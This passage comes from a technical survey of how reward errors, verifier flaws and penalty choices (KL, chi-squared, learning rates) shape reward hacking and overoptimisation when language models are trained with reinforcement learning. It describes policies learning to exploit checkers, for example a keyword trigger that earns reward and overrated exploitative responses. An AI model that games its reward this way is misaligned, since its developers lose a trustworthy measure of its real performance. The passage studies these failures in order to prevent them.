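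By contrast, a set of incomplete unit tests accepted many wrong programs without harming the policy. Training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the false acceptances did not become more common over 800 updates. These errors were systematic, but the policy did not learn a general way to trigger them.

Wrong answer keys are harder to classify as systematic or random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced the correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. When every reference was replaced, the trained model was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on clean data and no more accurate than one rewarded only for the right format. Its average reward was far higher than with clean data, because the key now matched mistakes it already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi count these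 as errors the policy cannot exploit. The policy did earn reward for them, but each problem had a different wrong answer, so it had no single habit to learn. That may be why accuracy fell gradually, rather than collapsing, as the share of wrong references grew.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results come from one random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

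### When the policy grades itself

Some training methods use no answer key. The policy generates several answers to each problem, and each answer that matches the majority gets a reward of 1. If the majority answer is wrong, training on this reward makes it more common, so the next majority is more likely to be wrong in the same way. The error in the reward therefore depends on the current policy.

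Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separated the effect of errors' dependence on the policy from the effect of their size. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic and added errors to exact rewards, setting the errors' size, direction and dependence on the policy separately. At the same average error, errors that followed the policy's own predictions did substantially more harm than errors independent of them. When the majority answer was correct, the dependence helped because it strengthened the right updates. False acceptances also did more harm than the same amount of false rejections.

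In a second experiment, they used majority voting and corrected part of its errors during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false acceptances | 66.6% |
| 30% of false acceptances | 75.4% |
| 50% of false acceptances | 83.1% |
| All false acceptances | 96.0% |
| All false rejections | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false acceptances helped as much as correcting every false rejection. This comparison alone would exaggerate the difference, because majority voting produces more false acceptances than false rejections. The first experiment, which held the amount of error equal, is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

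Having several separately trained copies of the model vote weakened the link between each copy and its own reward. With four copies, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 71.5%, compared with 93.2% for training on exact rewards. Using several copies also reduced the number of errors, so the weaker link does not explain the whole gain.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Shang and colleagues argue that we should judge a reward error by its effect on policy gradient, and that many systematic errors are harmless by that standard. They analyze gradient flow (the limit of very small steps) on a single prompt, where a response's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its proxy reward and the average.

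An overrated response therefore becomes less likely if its score is still below the average. Under gradient flow the average never falls, so the response stays below it. For example, if the average proxy reward starts at 0.1, scoring a terrible response at 0 instead of −1 does no damage. When responses share parameters, though, such a response can still become more likely because it resembles high-scoring ones. Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless for a limited time, as explained earlier.

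Reward errors can even speed up training when the best response is rare. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and all others have a reward of −1. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre response's logit about 40 times as fast as the best one's. If the best response is rare enough, the policy puts almost all its probability on the mediocre one, where the gradient nearly vanishes. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, that response's logit falls from the start, and the best response's logit rises almost twice as fast as under the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response's initial probability goes to zero.

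By the same mechanism, an error can do harm even if it doesn't give a bad response the highest score. If a bad response is common and the proxy gives it a middling score, the policy can stall on it.

One experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts that imposed two constraints on the answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could leave it meeting only that one, while with the stricter reward it learned to meet both. In other cases partial credit worked better, particularly if the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

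These results limit the claim that systematic errors are worse but do not refute the keyword experiments. With a single prompt, a rare response becomes more likely only when it is sampled itself. The "python" habit could spread from one arithmetic problem to all the others, so a low initial frequency gave little protection. The theory also leaves out sampling noise, deep networks and the KL penalty.

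### From automatic checkers to learned reward models

J is a special case of the covariance between true and proxy reward, which also applies to learned rewards. If a checker's errors are random and the policy's accuracy is a, this covariance is J · a(1 − a). Along the path of tilted policies, true reward rises as long as the covariance is positive. Random errors keep J constant, so the covariance never changes sign and true reward cannot peak and then decline along that path. A learned reward model's errors depend on the response, so the covariance can start positive and turn negative, as it does in the three-response problem.

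The reassuring results about random flips apply less well to a frozen reward model. In those experiments, the errors were either independent for each answer or unrelated to any property the policy could recognise. A frozen reward model repeats its errors and can make the same ones on similar responses.

Learned scores also have no natural maximum. Under a 0/1 checker, an exploitative answer can at best tie with a correct one. This is why training stalls once every answer scores 1, and why making the "python" trigger slightly unreliable was enough to prevent a complete collapse. A reward model can score an exploitative response above every good one. Training can then push the model from good responses to bad ones even after it has found the good ones, so results from checkers may understate the danger.

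The finding that a proxy's overall accuracy poorly predicts the outcome does seem to hold in experiments. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They compared the usual ranking accuracy with a version that ignores ranking errors when the worse responses score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

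## When does a KL penalty limit the damage, and when does it fail?

The main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the effect of systematic reward errors that developers cannot find. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy, whose responses usually resemble those used to train the reward model. How much this helps depends largely on how big the reward errors can get on responses the reference policy rarely produces.

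### What a large error costs

Suppose responses with a reward error of about t have probability q under the reference policy, and training raises this to a small probability p. The average error then rises by about p·t and the KL divergence by about p·ln(p/q), so the KL divergence rises by about ln(p/q)/t nats per unit of added error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ln(1/q) is about t²/2, so the KL divergence needed per unit of error rises with the size of the error. If the errors are exponentially distributed with mean 1, ln(1/q) equals t, and the KL divergence needed settles at about one nat per unit. But if the probability of an error above t falls only as 1/t³, ln(1/q) is 3·ln t, and the KL divergence needed per unit goes to zero.

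A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. The 1/t³ example is heavy-tailed and the other two are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the theoretical case for the penalty by proving that with light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average error, and that the largest possible rise in it goes to zero as the KL divergence does. In the exponential example, a policy at 0.01 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.15, and a policy at 1 nat by at most 2.1.

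### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

For heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average error and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They pick a threshold t and a constant c, then scale up the probabilities of all responses with errors above t until they total c/t. The average error rises by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/q), where q is now the reference probability of an error above t, and this bound goes to zero as t grows.

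The table works this out for c = 10 and errors of at least 1, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

If the new probability falls slightly more slowly, as 1/t^0.8, the average error grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

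The same construction works for a language model, because the reward depends only on the finished text. A light-tailed true reward can hardly change at such small KL divergences, so it stays at the reference policy's level while the proxy reward can go to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β does not help, because the penalised objective has no maximum at any β.

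Strictly speaking, no real reward model is heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context length can only score finitely many texts, but this guarantees little. If the errors span a range R, the sub-Gaussian bound from earlier limits the rise in average error to R·√(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, that is a tenth of the range, so a range in the thousands still allows the average error to rise by hundreds.

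### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which the true reward keeps rising as β goes to zero. The error and the true reward must be independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward must have no upper limit. Independence matters because r̂ = r* + e, so the tilted policy's weight exp(s·r̂) is the product of exp(s·r*) and exp(s·e). The true reward and the error therefore stay independent at every s for which the policy exists. The covariance between true and proxy reward then equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative, so the true reward cannot peak and fall.

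Strong optimisation can fail to find the best responses even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from the same paper, true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly. Strong optimisation selects mediocre responses because only they can have large errors, and the true reward never gets above 1.

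The errors in the three-response problem are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible. True reward still collapses at small β because the only response the reward model overrates, the exploitative C, is also the worst. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and true reward explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

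### Are real reward models light-tailed?

They tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous, with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Random samples provide little information about very rare responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average proxy reward by about 0.02. Selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would raise the reward far more for the same KL divergence.

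This is reassuring about these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

Even with heavy tails, training need not reach a catastrophic policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would grow together, and that true reward might rise too. Policy gradient also can only reinforce responses it samples, and it will almost never sample one whose probability under the reference policy is 10⁻¹².

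They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and stay within the target by exploiting less often or by giving up some quality. Once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality reduces it less than exploiting less often does, so they expect the true reward to end up near its starting level. This argument is based on a toy model and is not a general proof.

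Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail. This is harmless if extreme scores are errors, but not if the true reward itself has extreme values. For example, a trading agent whose reward is its clipped profit would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a loss at the lower limit.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

In the table above, the chi-squared divergence rises a hundredfold while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A limit on chi-squared would therefore rule these policies out, provided the error has a finite variance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). In its experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties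 kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is also too weak for ordinary errors caused by thin data. They want a method that does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. They measure coverage by the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, which equals 1 + χ². With a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose, even when a well-covered policy would be good enough.

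Their method penalises β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. If w is the probability ratio π/π_ref for a response, the optimum satisfies

w + ln w = (r̂ − Z)/β

where Z is a constant for each prompt. With the KL penalty alone, only ln w appears on the left, so w grows exponentially with the proxy reward. In the combined version, w outweighs ln w once it is large, so the growth is roughly linear. For proxy rewards that span a range R, the largest possible ratio falls from about exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β.

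In the three-response problem this makes a large difference:

| β | C, KL only | True reward, KL only | C, KL and chi-squared | True reward, KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.104 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | −0.19 | 0.008 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | −0.99 | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | −1.00 | 0.029 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −1.00 | 0.107 | 0.79 |

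With the combined penalty, the policy can make the good response B ten times as likely without making C a thousand times as likely. This works only because B starts out 99 times as common as C. If B were as rare as C, the penalty would limit both increases.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the statistical argument with an example of four responses, including a safe one with reference probability ½ and true reward ½. A good response (true reward 1) and a bad one (true reward 0) each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, so the data may well contain neither. The fitted reward model may then swap the scores of the good and bad responses. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.07, the KL optimum gives the bad response about half the probability. Even at the best β, the KL optimum earns 0.03 less true reward than always giving the safe response, compared with 0.003 less for the combined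 penalty. In a more elaborate version, no β gives an acceptable result with KL alone.

The formal guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ and a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward relative to any chosen policy is at most of order

V · exp(2R) · √(C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here C is the chosen policy's coverage, R the largest true reward, V a bound on the rewards implied by the trained policies, and |Π| the number of policies available to training. The proof assumes preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent the optimal policy. The factor exp(2R) is about 22,000 when R is 5. The best β also depends on quantities developers cannot observe. Most importantly for systematic error, the bound goes to zero as n grows because the theory treats whatever the labels express as the true reward, so if labellers prefer flattery, the guarantee applies to a reward that includes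 flattery.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a chi-squared penalty without assuming anything about the labels. They prove that the true gain can fall short of the proxy gain by at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, and that no smaller bound holds when only σ is known. A chi-squared penalty of suitable strength maximizes the guaranteed gain. If σ exceeds the standard deviation of the scores, no policy has a guaranteed gain. In the three-response problem, with σ = 0.095, their rule gives C a probability of 4%. It guarantees a gain in true reward of 0.64, and the actual gain is 0.82.

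In tests, simulated robots sampled many action sequences and weighted them by a learned score. With exponential weights and a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, strong optimisation never opened a drawer in 20 runs, although the imitation policy it started from succeeded in 10 out of 10. The chi-squared rule, with σ estimated from 100 ranked pairs, kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's true return on two tasks, preventing most of the damage but producing no gain. The rule also cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

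### Penalising only unfamiliar responses

Both penalties also discourage changes in regions where the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead penalise only responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. A token has support if this predictor gives it a positive probability in its context, and a response has support if all its tokens do. (A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so an implementation needs a cut-off.)

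The reward model was less accurate on unsupported responses. It agreed with a gold model on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported responses, compared with 75.9% of pairs with supported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common during ordinary training.

Dai and colleagues' method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value in the policy's estimate of future reward and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In theory, this converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They trained Alpaca-7B with three sizes of reward model and compared their method with PPO, a KL penalty, ensembles of four reward models and a limit on proxy reward. Gold reward kept rising with their method, while most of the others overoptimised. They tried several KL coefficients, but the penalty kept gold reward rising only near the reference policy.

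The method assumes that the reward model is right wherever it has data. In the three-response problem, a single misleading comparison involving C would be enough to give C support. The assumption also fails under common biases, such as a preference for long answers. Dai and colleagues also used labels from a model in these experiments, which vary less than human labels.

In practice, a KL penalty still helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several methods after tuning the strength of each separately. Training without any restraint usually improved only modestly on the supervised model, and a KL penalty did better. Penalising large gradients worked best overall, and its advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak.

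### Collapse onto responses the reference already gives

A policy can also have a small KL divergence from the reference after it stops producing most of the reference's responses. If it produces only responses that together have a 10% probability under the reference, and keeps their relative probabilities the same, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty is only 0.0023 points of reward.

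In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) blame this weakness for a failure in training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, until its accuracy on a separate test peaked. They then continued training from that model, using it as the new reference. Without a KL penalty, training reward kept rising but test accuracy fell. Penalty coefficients (β) from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and β = 1 prevented it but also stopped further progress.

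Raising the penalty coefficient β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), which the penalty targets, but reduced the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) much less. The reversed divergence is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives often. The researchers conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a few solution patterns that earned reward on the training problems but did not generalise.

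Their remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of sampled answers and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. Adding the correct answers was enough to stop the collapse, and the mixture raised the peak. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for this model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

These experiments used a reliable checker, so they do not measure how a KL penalty handles reward error. They suggest, however, that the penalty would do little to counter a reward model that favoured a narrow style the reference already uses. The remedy would be harder to apply in that case, because it needs a trustworthy way to pick correct answers.

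### When the code penalises something else

All of this assumes that training follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that some open-source code and published pseudocode does not follow this gradient. Such code applies automatic differentiation to an estimate of the divergence from sampled responses. The resulting gradient leaves out how changing the parameters changes which responses the policy samples.

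The consequences depend on the estimator. As before, w is the ratio π/π_ref for the sampled response.

| Estimator | Formula | Average gradient after differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | ln w | Zero |
| Variance-reduced | ln w + 1/w − 1 | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| Squared | ½(ln w)² | Gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |

The plain and variance-reduced estimators give the right divergence on average but the wrong gradient, while the squared estimator gives the right gradient but a biased divergence. Differentiating the plain estimator adds only noise, with no penalty. Early RLHF systems avoided this problem by subtracting β·ln w from the reward, because the policy gradient then accounts for how changing the policy changes which outputs are sampled.

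With the variance-reduced estimator, training has a different optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r̂(y))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This matters a great deal when a rare response is overrated. The reversed divergence charges the policy for taking probability away from the reference's usual responses, but not for how rare the response that receives it was. In the three-response problem at β = 1, C gets a probability of 45% instead of 0.6%, and the true reward is −0.35 instead of 0.22.

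Tang and Munos checked the theory on a problem with 100 possible responses and random rewards, averaging over 100 runs. The policy started at the reference and was updated with a learning rate of 1 and, by default, four samples per update. With correct gradients, it settled close to the intended optimum, and using 16 or 64 samples brought it closer. When they differentiated the plain estimator instead, the policy got no closer to the intended optimum than where it started. With the variance-reduced estimator, larger samples brought the policy closer to the optimum of the reversed penalty, but its distance from the intended optimum levelled off.

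The error made little difference in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems at low KL divergence, where the two divergences are nearly equal. It mattered when the policy started far from its target. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the variance-reduced version made little progress. Code that adds up separate penalties for each token also ignores the effect of a token on later ones, and correcting this made learning faster.

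These findings complicate the explanation in *ARMOR*. Its main runs used the variance-reduced estimator, whose gradient should in principle discourage the policy from dropping reference responses. Runs with the squared estimator showed the same instability and fit the explanation better.

Clipping the log-ratio is another common departure from the formula. Developers limit ln w to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the estimate. Tang and colleagues show that this changes the objective by up to β times the average amount cut off, and that more data does not reduce this bias. Lowering τ reduces noise but increases bias. To balance the two, they use a rule that bases the share of responses to clip on the sample size. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips the most extreme 14% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts, but only 1.4% for 100,000 prompts.

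Clipping removes the penalty where a rare exploit would incur most of it. In the three-response problem at β = 0.35, always giving C has a log-ratio of 6.9 nats and a penalised reward of −0.42, well below the optimum of 0.38. Clipping the log-ratio at τ = 3 means the penalty counts only 3 of those nats, so the penalised reward of always giving C rises to 0.95. The previous optimum, which has the best true reward that the KL penalty allows, now has a penalised reward of only 0.44.

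## What does the learning rate change, and what can it not change?

The learning rate does not change the policy that training converges to, as in the earlier quadratic example, whereas a mistake in the KL penalty does. Real runs have limited length, so the learning rate still affects how close they get to that policy. If the reward is systematically wrong, a run that stops before it gets there can produce a better policy.

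### One path at different speeds

In an idealised case, one can calculate every policy that training passes through. Take a policy with one logit per response, exact gradients, and natural-gradient updates, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. (This method is also known as mirror descent.) Update k changes each response's log-probability as follows:

log πₖ₊₁(y) = log πₖ(y) + η · [r̂(y) − β · log(πₖ(y)/π_ref(y))] + constant

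If πₖ is the tilted policy with strength sₖ, then the log-ratio in the brackets is sₖ · r̂(y) plus a constant. The next policy is therefore a tilted policy too, with

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + η(1 − βsₖ)

Training starts at the reference policy, where s₀ = 0, so

sₖ = (1 − (1 − ηβ)ᵏ)/β, or sₖ = ηk when β = 0

The learning rate, the number of steps and the penalty together determine a single number, s. The reference policy and the proxy reward determine which policy corresponds to each value of s.

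Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, confirmed one case numerically. They ran 400 such steps without a penalty at η = 0.05, which gives s = 20, and reached the same policy as the KL optimum at β = 0.05, where s is also 20.

The table follows the three-response problem with η = 0.1. Each cell gives s and then the true reward.

| Step | No penalty | β = 0.2 | β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
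| 10 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.20 |
| 30 | 3.00 / 0.48 | 2.27 / 0.44 | 1.88 / 0.38 |
| 50 | 5.00 / −0.19 | 3.18 / 0.47 | 2.38 / 0.46 |
| 100 | 10.00 / −0.99 | 4.34 / 0.12 | 2.78 / 0.48 |
| 300 | 30.00 / −1.00 | 4.99 / −0.19 | 2.86 / 0.49 |

True reward peaks at s = 2.84. Without a penalty, training passes the peak between steps 28 and 29, and by step 44 the policy is worse than at the start. With a penalty of β = 0.2, training passes the peak near step 42 and ends at the policy the unpenalised run reached at step 50, which has a true reward of −0.19. With β = 0.35, it settles just past the peak.

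At a tenth of the learning rate, the first two runs would pass the peak near steps 284 and 420, and the peak would still be 0.49. No combination of learning rate, run length and penalty does better on this path, although a policy that always gave the good response B would earn 1. Improving on 0.49 requires a different reward model, reference policy or kind of update. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) changes the kind of update. It treats reward hacking as drift away from a trusted direction of learning and projects the gradients back onto that direction, rather than limiting their size.

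If training follows a single path, true reward depends only on how far the policy has moved, whatever the KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports this pattern for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with several KL penalties. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same for all of them, and a penalty only made the score level off earlier. However, a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which would not happen if every run followed the same path. Lambert agrees that a higher penalty can mean more steps to reach the same point, but also expects it to reduce overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit, though they warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

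They also found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The path formula predicts this early in training, when KL is about s² · Var(r̂)/2, with s = ηk. This match is only weak evidence for the formula, because a policy moving steadily in any direction would show the same early growth.

### When steps are too large

Each update multiplies 1/β − s, the remaining distance to the fixed point, by 1 − ηβ, so training converges only if ηβ is below 2. If ηβ is between 1 and 2, s overshoots the fixed point on each update but lands closer to it. With β = 0.35 and η = 4, for example, s goes from 0 to 4, 2.4, 3.04 and 2.78 as it approaches 2.86. With η = 6, ηβ is 2.1, and s goes from 0 to 6, −0.6 and 6.66, landing further from the fixed point each time. A negative s means that the policy favours responses with low proxy reward.

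Momentum and less frequent refreshes of the sampling policy both lower the largest stable learning rate. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models the average training reward as a damped oscillator that relaxes towards a fixed point. In this model, stability depends on the product of the learning rate, the strength of the pull towards the fixed point, and the number of steps between refreshes. Training becomes unstable when this product exceeds 1 − μ, where μ is the momentum, the share of each update carried over into the next. With μ = 0.9 and a refresh at every step, the learning rate times the pull must stay below 0.1.

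These settings affect only how training approaches the fixed point. The model fitted the training reward curves of three language models well (R² of at least 0.91), but all those runs were in the smooth regime. Ghosh and colleagues tested the stability limit only on a small problem with one logit per response. Their curves also show training reward, so they provide no evidence about true reward when the training reward is wrong.

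### Schedules that stop short

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If step k has size ηₖ, the share of the distance to the fixed point that remains after n steps is

1 − βsₙ = (1 − η₁β)(1 − η₂β) … (1 − ηₙβ)

As long as every ηₖβ is below 1, this product goes to zero exactly when the step sizes sum to infinity, which is the first Robbins–Monro condition. If the reward error is systematic, training that meets this condition reaches the wrong policy.

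If the step sizes have a finite sum S, then s approaches S when β = 0, and approximately (1 − exp(−βS))/β when β is positive and the steps are small. Such a schedule acts as early stopping even if the run never ends. For example, with no penalty (β = 0) and an initial learning rate of 0.1, shrinking the rate by 4% per step gives S = 2.5 and a final true reward of 0.47, while shrinking it by 2% gives S = 5 and a final true reward of −0.19. Both runs look converged because the policy has stopped moving, but neither has reached a fixed point of the objective.

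A run whose step sizes sum to infinity can still be too slow to be practical. With step sizes of 0.1/k, the unpenalised run would need about a trillion steps to reach the peak. Every real run has a finite sum, and decaying the learning rate linearly to zero gives roughly half the sum of holding it constant for the same number of steps. Comparing two runs by their initial learning rates can therefore mislead.

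### Ordinary gradients, Adam and clipping

Real training uses other update rules, which follow different paths. Shang and colleagues showed that ordinary policy gradient barely moves rare responses at first. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which removes much of this difference between rare and common responses. An extreme simplification of Adam moves every logit by exactly η in the direction of its gradient. The table compares the three rules on the toy problem, with exact gradients, η = 0.1 and no penalty.

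| Update rule | Highest true reward | Exploitative C overtakes good B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.49 | Step 46 |
| Ordinary gradient | Above 0.99 | After more than 100,000 steps |
| Equal-sized steps (simplified Adam) | 0.97 | About step 58 |

The ordinary gradient raises B long before C, and once B dominates, C is so rare that its logit hardly moves. With equal-sized steps, the logits of B and C rise together at first, so B stays 99 times as likely as C. Near step 35, the average proxy reward exceeds B's score of 1. B's logit then starts to fall while C's keeps rising, and C takes over within about 23 steps.

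The toy problem exaggerates the protection that ordinary gradients give, because in a language model an exploit can spread between prompts, as the "python" keyword did. With a KL penalty, all three rules have the same fixed point. At β = 0.2, ordinary gradient would pass through much better policies than natural gradient does, but it would still eventually end at −0.19.

The distance covered per step also depends on the reward. On the idealised path with no penalty, doubling every score doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues point out that Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss, so with Adam and no penalty this doubling should make almost no difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that ordinary gradients vanish when a policy's responses to each prompt all get similar rewards. Training then slows down at any learning rate, even if the policy is far from its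 optimum.

PPO also limits how far the policy moves between batches of samples. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than about 20% in the favoured direction, clipping removes the incentive to change it further. This is a loose limit for whole responses. If each of 50 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the response becomes about 9,000 times more likely. The limit is also relative to a recent policy, not the original reference, so it restarts with every batch and does not cap the total distance the policy can move. Gao and colleagues report that it does make KL divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly.

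### Experiments with different learning rates

Few experiments seem to vary the learning rate and compare true reward with KL divergence. The closest for RLHF is *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025), which trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that rewards varied output. As a stand-in for true reward, GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

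| Model size | Learning rate | Outcome without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, better than the supervised model |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimised, no better than the supervised model |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with no entropy bonus, so its stability came from the low learning rate. But each run lasted about one pass through the data, so training at a tenfold lower rate also covered a much shorter distance. The result fits s = ηk, but it does not show that slow training is safer over the same distance. Testing that would require running the low rate about ten times as long.

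Runs with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 were stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three sizes, as would be expected if the penalty sets an endpoint and a low rate only postpones overoptimisation. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Çağatan and Akgün also tightened PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the policy still moved further with each update and eventually overoptimised. The odd result for the middle size may be chance, since each setting had only one run.

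Li and colleagues measured true accuracy exactly in a much smaller setting. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. On the idealised path, the share of accepted answers that are wrong cannot change, because right and wrong accepted answers have equal scores. This share started at 12.8%, so any change from that value measures a departure from the path.

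With Adam, the departure depended on the learning rate. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the wrong share fell in all ten seeds at the three lowest rates and rose in all ten at the two highest. True accuracy was 97% at a learning rate of 0.001 but 28% at 0.01. A similar reversal occurred when each problem had a separate policy, so shared parameters were not the cause.

When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the wrong share rose by an average of 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001, which is within the margin of error. At 0.003 it rose by 60 points, although the proxy reward was almost the same. Sharing one network across the problems mattered here because each problem's update made the same wrong answer more likely on the others. Training a separate copy of the network for each problem removed the extra harm from a widely accepted answer.

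A strong KL penalty returned the policy to the idealised path, but this did not always help. When each problem had a different wrong answer, β = 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting value and cut true accuracy from 98% to 82%. Without the penalty, training had been removing those errors.

Larger models also depart from the path of policies traced by varying β. In theory, repeatedly resetting the KL reference is equivalent to using a smaller β. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no fixed β matched the gold scores that resets achieved on Reddit summaries. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by the gold model, but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%).

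The paper attributes the gains to a side effect of taking finite steps. If f is the loss that training minimises, a run with learning rate η approximately follows the gradient of f + (η/4)‖∇f‖², so it favours regions where the loss is flat. In the Pythia runs, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses as the gradient shrank. The extra term has zero gradient wherever ∇f is zero, so it does not move any fixed point of f. If f has several fixed points, the learning rate can still affect which one training reaches.

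## When should training stop, and can that be known without the true reward?

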